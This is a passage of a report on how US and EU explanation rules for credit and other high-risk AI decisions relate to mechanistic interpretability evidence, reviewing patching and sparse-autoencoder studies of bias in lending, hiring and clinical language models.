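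Published accounts conflict on whether the two circulars are still in effect after the bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. The circulars interpreted Regulation B and created no duties of their own. Withdrawing them would remove the bureau's stated view about algorithms, but the duty to give specific, principal reasons would remain.

A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 made a more substantial change by removing the effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice that was neutral on its face could be unlawful if it fell more heavily on a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. An examiner could start from approval rates for men and women without showing that the lender had treated anyone differently because of sex. Without the test, more depends on whether sex influenced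 the decision. This arguably makes evidence from inside a model more relevant to fair lending, although a model's use of information about sex would not by itself establish what the lender intended.

### How accurate a reason has to be

Accuracy is harder to test than specificity. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the wording of the US rules and the purposes of the underlying laws require the stated reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. Researchers call this property faithfulness, and an explanation can lack it while still sounding plausible to the applicant.

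Researchers have proposed several measures of faithfulness, and the measures can disagree. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to refusing application $x$, and let $R$ be the set of facts offered as reasons. Two of the measures that Shanklin and colleagues examine are

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

where $x^{R}$ keeps only the facts in $R$ and $x^{\setminus R}$ deletes them. A low sufficiency score counts as more faithful, because it means that the stated reasons nearly reproduce the refusal without the rest of the application. For comprehensiveness a high score is better, since it means that the refusal weakens once those reasons are gone.

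In an invented example, an application mentions low income, high debt and late payments, and the model refuses it with a probability of 0.90. The lender wants to name one principal reason.

| Reason offered | Refusal probability with only this fact | Refusal probability without this fact | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
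| Late payments | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Low income is the better reason by the first measure because it has a larger effect on its own. Late payments are the better reason by the second because, combined with debt, they make a strong case for refusal even when income is missing. Denoising and noising can disagree in a similar way, but here the lender changes the application rather than the model's activations.

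Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three measures, these two and a third called infidelity, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity applies to explanations that give every input a numerical weight, and measures how well those weights predict the change in the model's score when the inputs change. They conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that leaves several choices open, such as which comparisons to make and how to combine the results. On this view, a lender has to justify its choice of test by the purpose of the notice, because the word "accurate" doesn't specify which test to use.

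### European law

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and it spreads the duty to explain across more parties than Regulation B does. Its main obligations concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use can be both.

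Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must let authorities assess whether the system complies with the Act. Annex IV requires it to cover, among other things, the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for and the relevance of its different parameters. The provider must also describe the architecture, the data and the testing, and include dated and signed test reports.

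Annex IV comes closest of the rules discussed here to requiring information about a model's internals. But the components it refers to are pieces of software and how they fit together, not attention heads or MLP layers. A provider could describe a transformer's architecture and general logic without tracing any output through it. Some compliance software nevertheless uses component attributions in documentation that its developers present as meeting Annex IV.

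Article 13 requires the provider to design a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions. Where applicable, the instructions must cover any technical capability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output. This gives a bank using a vendor's credit model a firmer basis for demanding information than SR 26-2 does, but not a right to the model's parameters or activations.

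Article 86 gives applicants their own right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from most kinds of Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Because a human may have made the final decision, the explanation also has to cover how the organisation used the output. AI in medical devices generally counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so many clinical systems fall outside this right.

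The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 11 and 13, so the delay does not necessarily apply to it.

Europeans already have a related right under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what this right means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet indicated poor creditworthiness.

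The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. If the company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

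The ruling counts against giving an applicant a table of 157 component shares, even if the arithmetic is exact, because such a table would be close to the step-by-step description the court rejected. A statement that the lender would have approved the application with 5,000 euros less debt would probably be more useful to the applicant. The lender can check that statement by running the model again with the lower debt figure.

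### The rules compared

| Rule and status | Who must explain | To whom | About what | Does it mention model internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2: US guidance, not enforceable; excludes generative and agentic AI | No enforceable duty; describes sound practice for banks | Mainly the bank's own validators and managers | Design, assumptions, performance and limits | Interpretability measures, as one option |
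| OCC framework: US guidance for examiners | No new duty on banks | Examiners may ask questions | Purpose, consequences, controls and testing | Explainability, as a factor in rating risk |
| Regulation B: binding US law | Creditor | Applicant | Specific, principal reasons for adverse action | No |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV: binding EU law, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | Provider | Authorities | General logic, design, data and testing | Architecture and parameters, in general terms |
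| AI Act, Article 13: same status and date | Provider | Deployer | How to interpret and use the output | No specific internals |
| AI Act, Article 86: binding EU law | Deployer | Affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), as interpreted in C-203/22: binding EU law, in force | Organisation responsible for the automated decision | Person the data concerns | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Logic involved; a formula alone is not enough |

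## The case for component attributions as audit evidence

Researchers at Discover and at the British bank Barclays, writing in a personal capacity, have tried these techniques on financial prompts, partly hoping to help firms explain language models to regulators. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) expect mechanistic interpretability to become "increasingly vital" as more firms adopt such models. The general argument for using component attributions as audit evidence is stronger than the evidence from either team's experiments.

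### Causes and repeatable tests

An auditor who patches a model experiments on the parameters that produced the decision. Some other methods explain a substitute instead. LIME, for example, fits a linear model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case, and its explanation describes the linear model. A lender could also prompt the language model to explain its decision, but the reply would be new text that might not match the computation behind the earlier answer.

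Patching also tests whether a component causes the model's answer. Suppose a head attends strongly to "She" whenever the model reports a fair lending violation. The head's output might drive the answer or make no difference. An auditor can find out by replacing that output while keeping the prompt the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly contrasts patching, which supports "definitive causal claims", with the logit lens and probing (training a small classifier to detect a property in the activations), which find correlations. The causal argument applies mainly to patching, because logit attribution changes nothing in the model.

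In one respect an auditor is better placed than a medical researcher, who can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug and has to compare groups. The auditor can run the same prompt both ways. If $\text{LD}(x)$ is the logit difference on prompt $x$, and $c'$ is the output that component $c$ gave on another prompt, the effect of the swap is

$$\tau_c(x) = \text{LD}(x \mid c \leftarrow c') - \text{LD}(x)$$

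The auditor can compute both terms, so no hidden difference between two applicants can account for the result.

However, a patching result establishes only the effect of one particular swap. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that patching results depend on the two prompts, how they differ, the size of the patched piece and the measure of behaviour. Interpreting a component as one that "detects discrimination" therefore requires evidence beyond a large patching effect.

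The third attraction is that other people can repeat the test. A second examiner who has the weights, both prompts and the name of the component should get the same logits, apart from small rounding differences. Examiners cannot repeat a loan officer's reasoning with one thought replaced. Repeatability would suit the "effective challenge" that US bank regulators describe, in which independent experts check the developers' work. However, repeating a recorded patch is an easier test than having a second examiner find the important components from scratch.

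The case also draws on a philosophical argument by Ayonrinde and Jaburi. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, and concludes that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined property. If they are right, there is a definite answer when two auditors disagree about how well an explanation fits a model. Even then, a list of attention heads is not necessarily an explanation in this sense.

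### Discover's fair lending experiments

Golgoon and colleagues were interested in compliance monitoring, where a lender reviews its conversations with customers for signs that it has broken the law. They wrote template complaints about unwanted calls, deceptive practices and discrimination, but their experiments covered only fair lending. In one template, a customer complains of paying a higher rate than a neighbour, and the researchers can fill in the reason as "elderly", "single mother" or another protected group.

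In the first experiment, each prompt described a complaint and asked whether it was an example of a violation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. GPT-2 Small favoured "Yes" by an average logit difference of 0.81. An auditor would also want the figure for complaints that describe no violation, because a preference for "Yes" regardless of the complaint would also raise the average.

The model classified complaints and made no credit decision, so even a complete account of why it flagged a complaint would not explain why a lender refused a loan. The researchers used no customer data or internal Discover data, and did not develop or fine-tune a model for this purpose.

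They began with the logit lens, which showed that the preference for "Yes" generally grew from layer to layer. MLP layers 2 and 4 added a lot to this preference, while MLP layer 10 and attention layer 0 reduced it. Heads 11.4, 8.9 and 6.3 had the largest positive shares, and heads 0.6, 11.0 and 10.7 had large negative ones.

Golgoon and colleagues suggested that the compliance task is far more complex than the indirect object task, where they said only attention layers matter. This contrast is too sharp, since GPT-2 Small fails the indirect object task when researchers ablate every MLP layer after the first. The model can need its MLP layers even if their direct shares are small.

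For activation patching, the researchers switched from complaints to loan comparisons, using four pairs of prompts. The clean prompts were versions of the loan prompt, in which a man gets a larger loan than a woman with a higher credit score. In each pair, the corrupted prompt replaced the woman with a second man by changing her name and turning "She" into "He". The scores, loan amounts and closing question about gender stayed the same. The model favoured "Yes" on the clean prompts and "No" on the corrupted ones.

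The team then patched clean activations into the corrupted runs. Patching the residual stream had most of its effect at six positions: both mentions of the second applicant's name, the pronoun, the second mention of the first applicant's name, the word "gender" and the end of the prompt. Information from the second applicant's name began to reach the end of the prompt around layers 5 and 6. Attention layers 8 and 10 helped restore "Yes", while layer 9 had the opposite effect.

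Heads 10.2, 10.7 and 11.3 had the largest positive scores among the later heads. Further patching showed that head 10.2 mattered mainly through its values, which carry the information it copied. Some heads in layer 0 mattered through their queries and keys, which control where a head reads from.

None of the three later-layer heads that patching identified was among the top three in the attribution analysis. Golgoon and colleagues used logit attribution to measure direct effects on one kind of prompt and patching to measure total effects on another, so the difference could come from the technique, the prompts or both.

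Head 10.7 changed sign, from negative under attribution to positive under patching. The two results can be consistent, even on a single pair of prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head's share is −0.3 on the clean prompt and −0.8 on the corrupted one, so it pushes towards "No" both times. Patching its clean output into the corrupted run replaces −0.8 with −0.3. If the scale and the later components stay the same, the logit difference rises by 0.5 and the head gets a positive patching score.

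Alternatively, the head may do different things with complaints and with loan comparisons. Running both analyses on the same prompts would help distinguish these possibilities. Until someone does that, a report to a regulator could not simply describe head 10.7 as pushing the model toward or away from a finding of discrimination.

### Barclays' experiments with financial sentences

Tatsat and Shater also used GPT-2, on general financial knowledge. (Much of the rest of their study concerns sparse autoencoders, a different technique, on Google's Gemma models.)

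The first logit lens test used a sentence about what the stock price of a company with good earnings "will likely" do. In layers 0 to 4, the logit of "fall" was higher than that of "rise". From layer 5 the preference moved towards "rise", and it was strongest in layers 9 and 10. When the sentence mentioned recession risk instead, words such as "fall" and "decline" became more prominent in later layers.

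The researchers interpret this as the deeper layers refining the model's judgment. But the early preference for "fall" may mean little, because the logit lens takes the unembedding matrix, which normally acts on the last layer's output, and applies it to vectors that later layers have yet to process. Their formula for the logit lens also leaves out the final normalisation layer. In GPT-2 that layer both rescales the vector and reweights its entries, so code that follows the formula literally could get the sign of a logit difference wrong.

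The second experiment used eight prompts, each with a right and a wrong ending. In one, about a company whose revenue grows steadily, the right word for its stock price was "increase" and the wrong one was "decrease". Another asked what bond prices do when interest rates rise. The prompts test textbook associations, and none involves a decision about a customer. Heads 8.5, 10.5 and 10.7 pushed the output strongly towards the right answers, while 9.4 and 9.6 pushed it away from them.

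Tatsat and Shater call this experiment "attribution patching", but what they describe is ordinary activation patching. Attribution patching normally means the faster estimate

$$\text{estimated effect of } c = \left(a_c^{\text{clean}} - a_c^{\text{corrupted}}\right) \cdot \nabla_{a_c}\text{LD}$$

where $a_c$ is the component's activation and the gradient shows how the logit difference responds to small changes in it. The mix-up matters for an audit file, because a reader could take measured effects for estimates.

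The corrupted prompts are a more serious problem. In the printed example, the clean and corrupted sentences differ only in their endings, "increase" in the clean one and "decrease" in the corrupted one. GPT-2 passes no information from later positions to earlier ones, so the activations up to "likely", where the model has to predict the ending, are the same in both runs. Swapping them can't change the prediction, and the recovery formula would divide by zero.

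The published heatmap nevertheless shows clear effects. Either the researchers measured the output after the final word, or their corrupted prompts differed in some other way. An examiner would need to know which before relying on the three heads. GPT-2's weights are public, but repeating the test also requires the exact prompts and measurement position.

### Fair lending or names?

All these experiments used GPT-2 Small, so we can compare their attention heads with those that Wang and colleagues studied in the indirect object task.

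| Experiment | Main heads favouring the answer | Main heads opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: direct effects, choosing between two names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Golgoon and colleagues: attribution on complaints | 6.3, 8.9, 11.4 | 0.6, 10.7, 11.0 |
| Golgoon and colleagues: patching on loan comparisons | 0.4, 1.7, 2.1, 10.2, 10.7, 11.3 | 0.10, 5.0, 9.6, 10.6 |
| Tatsat and Shater: patching on financial sentences | 8.5, 10.5, 10.7 | 9.4, 9.6 |

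The Discover team's value patches also identified 9.9, 10.10 and 11.10, bringing the total found by some form of patching in the loan comparisons to eight heads in the last three layers. Seven of them, all but 11.3, are name movers, negative name movers or backup name movers in the indirect object circuit. Of the 36 heads in these layers, 13 have one of those roles, so a random choice of eight would include about three heads with those roles.

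The early heads overlap as well. Two of the three layer-0 heads whose queries and keys mattered, 0.1 and 0.10, are duplicate-token heads, which respond to a repeated word. The loan comparisons mention each applicant's name twice.

This suggests that patching may have found how GPT-2 Small keeps track of names rather than how it reasons about fair lending. Golgoon and colleagues don't draw this inference from the overlap, but it fits their prompts, because only a name and a pronoun differed between the clean and corrupted versions. A model could answer every pair correctly by replying "Yes" whenever the two applicants differ in sex, while ignoring their credit scores and loans. Components that handle those numbers would score about zero unless the applicant's sex changed what those components did.

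Other evidence counts against the inference. Heads 9.6 and 10.7 have opposite signs in the loan comparisons and the indirect object task, and the loan answer is "Yes" or "No" instead of a name, so the heads can't have exactly the same function in both. The same two heads also appear in the Barclays results, with the same signs as in Discover's patching, although the Barclays prompts contain no people's names. Perhaps the heads copy or suppress words in general, not just names. But the corrupted prompts at Barclays are unclear, so it is risky to rely much on this.

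An auditor could test the idea by patching with a corrupted prompt that keeps the man and the woman but swaps their credit scores. If 10.2 and 10.7 still had large effects, they would be carrying information beyond the applicants' sex. If GPT-2 Small gave the same answer to both prompts, it would not be distinguishing discrimination from an ordinary difference in credit scores.

### Studies closer to lending decisions

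Golgoon and colleagues suggested moving to models with about 7 billion parameters, such as Llama 2 and Mistral. Later researchers have studied decisions closer to those that interest a bank examiner, though some did not use component attributions.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) asks a language model to approve or refuse mortgages and reads its decisions from the logits. The researchers varied whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. They then ran a regression on both the decision and its margin, a measure of the model's confidence. In simplified notation, for application $i$,

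$$M_i = \alpha + \beta B_i + \sum_k \left(\gamma_k + \delta_k B_i\right) C_{ik} + \theta^{\top} X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $M_i$ is the margin, $B_i$ is 1 for a Black name and 0 otherwise, and $C_{ik}$ is 1 if the credit score is in band $k$. $X_i$ includes income, location, loan amount and the loan's size relative to the property's value. The racial gap in band $k$ is $\beta + \delta_k$, so it can differ between applicants with weak and strong credit.

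A model's outputs can look fair while its internal processing is biased. Suppose two applications differ only in a protected characteristic, and the logit difference between approval and refusal is 1.2 for the first and 0.7 for the second. The lender approves both, so comparing approval rates reveals no disparity. If the lender later requires a difference of at least 1.0, it will refuse the second applicant. This risk is probably the best practical reason to look beyond a model's decisions. In this example, however, the logit differences alone reveal the gap, so component attributions would have to add something else, such as where in the model it arises.

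Changing a model's internal activations can also reduce bias in its lending recommendations. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) did this with a control vector, a fixed direction applied to the activations. It cut the average gap in loan terms between White and Black applicants by about a third, and by up to 70 per cent in the most biased cases. This shows that an internal change can alter a lending outcome, which neither bank's study of GPT-2 shows. The experiment doesn't identify which components caused the gap, and the researchers say they had no clean way to determine which causal pathway was most responsible. They also acknowledge that lenders don't normally let a language model make lending decisions directly.

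*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 study that traced gender bias to certain late attention heads and reduced it by retraining only those heads. A successful repair is useful evidence because it tests a prediction that follows from the attribution. The survey adds that models often encode demographic, social and cultural biases more diffusely, and a short list of heads would be less useful in those cases.

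### Does the AI Act require circuits?

At least one toolkit already turns component attributions into compliance documents. Glassbox, a mostly open-source package, finds influential attention heads and drafts the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Its founder, the researcher Ajay Mahale, says on the Glassbox website that point 2(d) of Annex IV "demands circuit-level documentation".

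Point 2(d) on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page requires the provider to describe where the training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them. Point 2(b) requires a description of the system's general logic, and points 2(e) and 3 cover technical measures that help deployers interpret its outputs. A provider might use circuits to help meet those points, but none of them mentions circuits or attention heads.

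*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes the duties across EU law as largely framed around systems and decisions. It predicts that compliance for AI agents will depend more on records of inputs, actions, approvals and outcomes.

Glassbox's own features also count against the claim that Annex IV requires circuit-level documentation. For a model whose weights are private, such as GPT-4, Glassbox drafts the same nine sections by changing the prompt and comparing the answers, without tracing any circuit. If the claim were true, those drafts could never satisfy Annex IV.

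The website also advertises "100% Annex IV sufficiency" and 61.4 per cent circuit coverage. These figures come from the indirect object task and have nothing to do with the annex. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) ran 50 indirect object sentences through GPT-2 Small and found six heads that accounted for 61.4 per cent of the logit difference. The heads scored 100 per cent for sufficiency, but ablating them removed only 22 per cent of the logit difference on average, which Mahale attributes to backup mechanisms. The harmonic mean of the sufficiency and ablation scores was 36.0 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for six heads chosen at random.

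The package page for Glassbox includes an example closer to lending: "The loan applicant has a credit score of 620. The bank decision is". It treats "approved" as the correct next word, though the prompt gives no income, debts or lending policy. The page gives GPT-2 Small a B for explainability with a combined score of 0.61, though its scale requires at least 0.65 for that grade. The grade measures how well a set of heads accounts for the model's preference between two words, not whether approval was sound or lawful.

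The website describes the reports as "court-ready" and accepted by the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The package page, however, describes them as documentation aids that do not guarantee compliance, and states that no EU regulatory body has endorsed the grading thresholds.

Mahale's later paper, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), is more cautious still. It cites points 2(b) and 2(e) of the amended annex, not 2(d), and tests whether different analysts would file the same statement about a model. Across thousands of combinations of defensible settings, again for GPT-2 Small and the indirect object task, pairs of combinations led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time.

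## The case for treating them as leads that other tests must confirm

Many of the researchers who develop activation patching claim less for it than Glassbox's website does. They think a patching result shows an investigator where to look, and that a separate test must confirm it before anyone relies on it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats any description of what a component does as a hypothesis, and acknowledges that people in the field have often mistaken such hypotheses for conclusions.

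An investigator can validate a description of a model by using it to predict what the model will do. Wang and colleagues did this when they predicted that repeating both names would cause GPT-2 Small to make more errors. An investigator can also use the description to work out how the output would differ under changed conditions, or to guide a practical repair, which the investigator then compares with simpler methods.

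In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda recommends the fast method of that name mainly for generating hypotheses, which researchers should then explore with more rigorous techniques. Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls for outside tests across the whole field in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team had found it "easy to fool ourselves" and wants researchers to check their insights against objective tasks or falsifiable predictions, after trying simple methods such as prompting.

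The DeepMind team's example is its own work on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions, called latents, from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers label each latent by looking at the text that activates it most. The team predicted that classifiers built on latents would perform better on unfamiliar data, but they generally did not.

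### Gender and race in clinical models

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, to write short case descriptions of patients. Women made up 94 per cent of the patients it described with multiple sclerosis, compared with about 76 per cent of real patients in the United States. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the figures were 98 and 64 per cent.

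To find where the model held gender, the researchers saved the MLP output at "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male". They wrote it into the case-description prompt at one token and one layer at a time, and scored each patch by

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_*(\text{Male}) - p(\text{Male})}{1 - p(\text{Male})}$$

where $p$ and $p_*$ are the probabilities of "Male" before and after the patch. A rise from 0.10 to 0.55 would score 0.5, half the possible increase. Layer 18 stood out, at the last token of the disease's name.

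Patching that activation at its recorded size did not make the patients male. When the researchers doubled it first, every patient became male, and the text remained about as fluent, as measured by another model. This shows that writing to layer 18 can set the patient's gender, but it is weak evidence that layer 18 normally does so, because the activation was twice its recorded size. The evidence is better for making patients female. An undoubled activation from a prompt about preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8 to 96 per cent. The search and the test also overlapped, because multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis were among the six conditions the researchers had used to find the layer.

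A test outside medicine avoided this overlap. The researchers took the activation for "prostate" from a prompt about prostate cancer and patched it into sentences such as "The nurse was fired because", which the model had continued with "she". They used 20 sentences to choose a multiplier of 5. The patch then changed the gender in 25 of the other 26 sentences.

Race was more spread out across layers. Patches at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20 affected it, and patching several neighbouring layers together worked better than patching one.

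The researchers then had the model judge from a hospital summary whether a patient with anxiety was at risk of depression, a task closer to a clinical decision. They chose the layer and multiplier using 100 summaries and tested them on 1,000. The model classified patients as at risk 3.5 percentage points more often with a female activation patched in than with a male one. Patching in race gave a gap of 8.25 points between Black and white patients, though this varied a lot between prompts. Stating the patient's gender in the prompt instead gave a gap of 3.6 points, and stating race gave 4.3.

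This experiment shows that an internal representation of gender or race can affect a clinical judgement. It doesn't confirm the earlier location, because Ahsan and colleagues patched the whole residual stream at the last token here, whereas they had previously patched an MLP output at the disease's name.

The follow-up study is a better example for an auditor because it reports a confirmation test that mostly failed. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They trained a classifier to predict patients' race from the latents active in their discharge notes. Only 4.3 per cent of the notes mentioned race. The most predictive latent responded to "African American", and also to cocaine use and incarceration. Increasing its activity made the models much more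 likely to predict that a patient would become belligerent. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race.

Up to this point the latent looked like a good target for repair. Setting it to zero reduced the over-representation of Black patients in invented case descriptions more than an instruction to avoid stereotypes did.

| Condition in the case description | Share of Black patients before | With the instruction | With the latent removed |
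|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B model) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension (2B model) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B model) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ahsan and Wallace then used patient notes and scenarios about pain medication to measure how the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" shifted when they changed only the patient's stated race. This time they removed all seven or nine latents related to race. The racial gap did not change in three of five tests. It fell from 0.51 to 0.46 for uterine fibroids and from 0.18 to 0.15 for gestational hypertension. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap more in four of the five tests, but overcorrected in the fifth.

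They also report that removing the latents changed the logit difference itself by 0.01 to 2.9 per cent. The racial gap is more informative than this figure, because an edit could remove all the influence of race and barely change a strong overall preference for "Yes". The researchers suggest that race may be more entangled with clinical concepts in realistic notes. A regulator who had seen only the case descriptions would have expected the edit to work.

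### Race and gender in hiring

In a hiring study, an edit to language models' internals reduced bias that instructions had failed to prevent. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave the models pairs of CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender and asked whether to interview each candidate. With short prompts and an instruction against bias, the models treated the groups almost equally. Adding details from a company's careers page, or telling the model to accept only the top 10 per cent, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

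The researchers edited four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, they averaged the activations for each group at each layer and took the difference as a direction for race or gender, after some rescaling. The edit moves every activation to a neutral point along each direction:

$$v' = v - \sum_{d} \big(v \cdot u_d - b_d\big)\, u_d$$

where $v$ is the activation, $u_d$ is the direction for attribute $d$, with length one, and $b_d$ is halfway between the two groups' averages along it. If prompts about Black candidates averaged 3 along the race direction and prompts about White candidates averaged 1, the edit would set every candidate to 2.

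Applying the edit at every layer and token reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a university alumni group, such as Howard's or Georgetown's. The directions came from different prompts, so this is good evidence that they carry information about race in general and don't just respond to names.

The side effects varied by model. The table gives interview rates with the realistic prompts and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

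| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks say that the changes in interview rates mainly reflect the correction of bias, which seems doubtful for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size by raising the lower rate would increase the average by 6 points, but the average rose by 13.5. The edit probably also made this model more lenient, which an employer would want to know.

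The edit covers the whole model, so its success confirms a direction but not the role of any particular head or layer. The researchers' attribution patching results suggested that models with more influential race and gender latents later showed more bias, but they had few models and worried about cherry-picking. When they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, they got inconsistent results. They put this work in an appendix as a direction for future research, which on this view is the right way to treat an unconfirmed lead.

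In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) found a more localised target in two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, which decided on invented university and job applicants. They searched for directions in the residual stream where swapping in another applicant's values had the same effect on the decision as swapping the name. The two effects matched best at the last token, around layers 10 to 12 in Gemma. Replacing each applicant's values there with the average across races cut a measure of bias by 37 to 57 per cent. The target still spanned 500 of the stream's 2,048 dimensions.

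The directions found for university admissions also helped with hiring, but the repair could fail when the researchers changed the layout of the admissions prompt or stated race explicitly. A lender that revised its prompt would need to repeat the test.

Nguyen and Tan also show why a bias score needs a second measure. An instruction disavowing affirmative action reduced Gemma's bias score in hiring from 8.55 to zero because the model rejected everyone.

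### Concepts in a mortality model

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, scored each concept's contribution to a prediction and then checked the scores. Their models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, use discharge notes from intensive care to predict whether the patient will die within 30 days. Such models can learn to rely on templates and section breaks, which may correlate with death at one hospital for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition.

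The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the models' middle and late layers. A language model labelled each latent three times, and they suppressed a latent during fine-tuning only if all three labels called it a formatting or de-identification artefact unrelated to mortality. For the remaining latents, they estimated each one's contribution to the logit of death as

$$A_j(x) = \sum_t z_{t,j}\,\big(\nabla_{h_t} s \cdot w_j\big)$$

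where $z_{t,j}$ is the activity of latent $j$ at token $t$, $w_j$ is its direction, $s$ is the logit and $h_t$ is the model's activation at that token. This is the gradient shortcut of attribution patching, with zero in place of the other prompt's activation. In ClinicalBERT, palliative care was among the concepts that raised the predicted risk most, and walking independently was among those that lowered it most.

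On 30 held-out notes, Mu and Chen removed the latents one at a time and measured the exact change. The estimated and exact rankings correlated at 0.976. An auditor could therefore trust the estimates in this model instead of running the exact removals, which take more computation. The check doesn't show that "palliative care" is the right name for the latent, and no clinician reviewed the labels.

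Suppressing the artefacts improved one ClinicalBERT model's AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858. AUROC is the chance that the model predicts a higher risk for a patient who died than for one who survived. The model's probability estimates also became slightly more accurate. But for one version of Clinical-Longformer, AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.864.

The most persuasive test was a control in which the researchers blocked an equal number of latents labelled as relevant to mortality. This made ClinicalBERT's predictions worse, while blocking latents labelled as artefacts made them better. The labels therefore had some predictive value, and the improvement did not come merely from removing latents. But all the notes came from one institution, so the experiment could not test whether removing artefacts makes the model more reliable at other hospitals, which is the main reason to remove them.

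### A workflow for confirmation

These studies suggest an order of work for an auditor. In an invented example, head 14.3 of a lending model appears to use the applicant's sex.

1. **State the hypothesis.** It might be that head 14.3 carries the applicant's sex to the last position and lowers the logit of approval for women. The auditor also writes down what result would count against it.
2. **Fix the prompts and the metric.** Both can change which components look important, so the auditor chooses them before seeing any patching results.
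3. **Search on one set of applications.** Attribution patching is accurate enough for a first pass. In a model with 156 heads and MLP layers, a test that each irrelevant component has a 5 per cent chance of passing could let through about eight by luck.
4. **Confirm on a held-out set.** The auditor runs exact activation patching on new applications, for head 14.3 and for some randomly chosen heads. Statistical tests can then show whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.
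5. **Edit the model.** If the hypothesis is right, removing the information about sex from the head's output should shrink the gap between men and women. The auditor also tries a plain instruction in the prompt, as a baseline.
6. **Measure real decisions.** This means approval rates for each group, the overall approval rate and later defaults, with the full prompt that the lender uses.
7. **Report failures.** The file includes heads that failed at step 4 and any kinds of application where the edit did not work.

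None of these studies completes every step, because none measured decisions in actual use. Steps 4 and 6 are the most useful for distinguishing a lead from a finding. The case descriptions in Ahsan and Wallace's study would have passed a weaker version of step 6, but the hospital notes did not.

### Whether a successful edit shows what the model uses

The main objection is that the edit in step 5 might change a decision by introducing a new influence, without revealing anything about how the model normally decides. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already warned that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component was necessary or the best one to edit.

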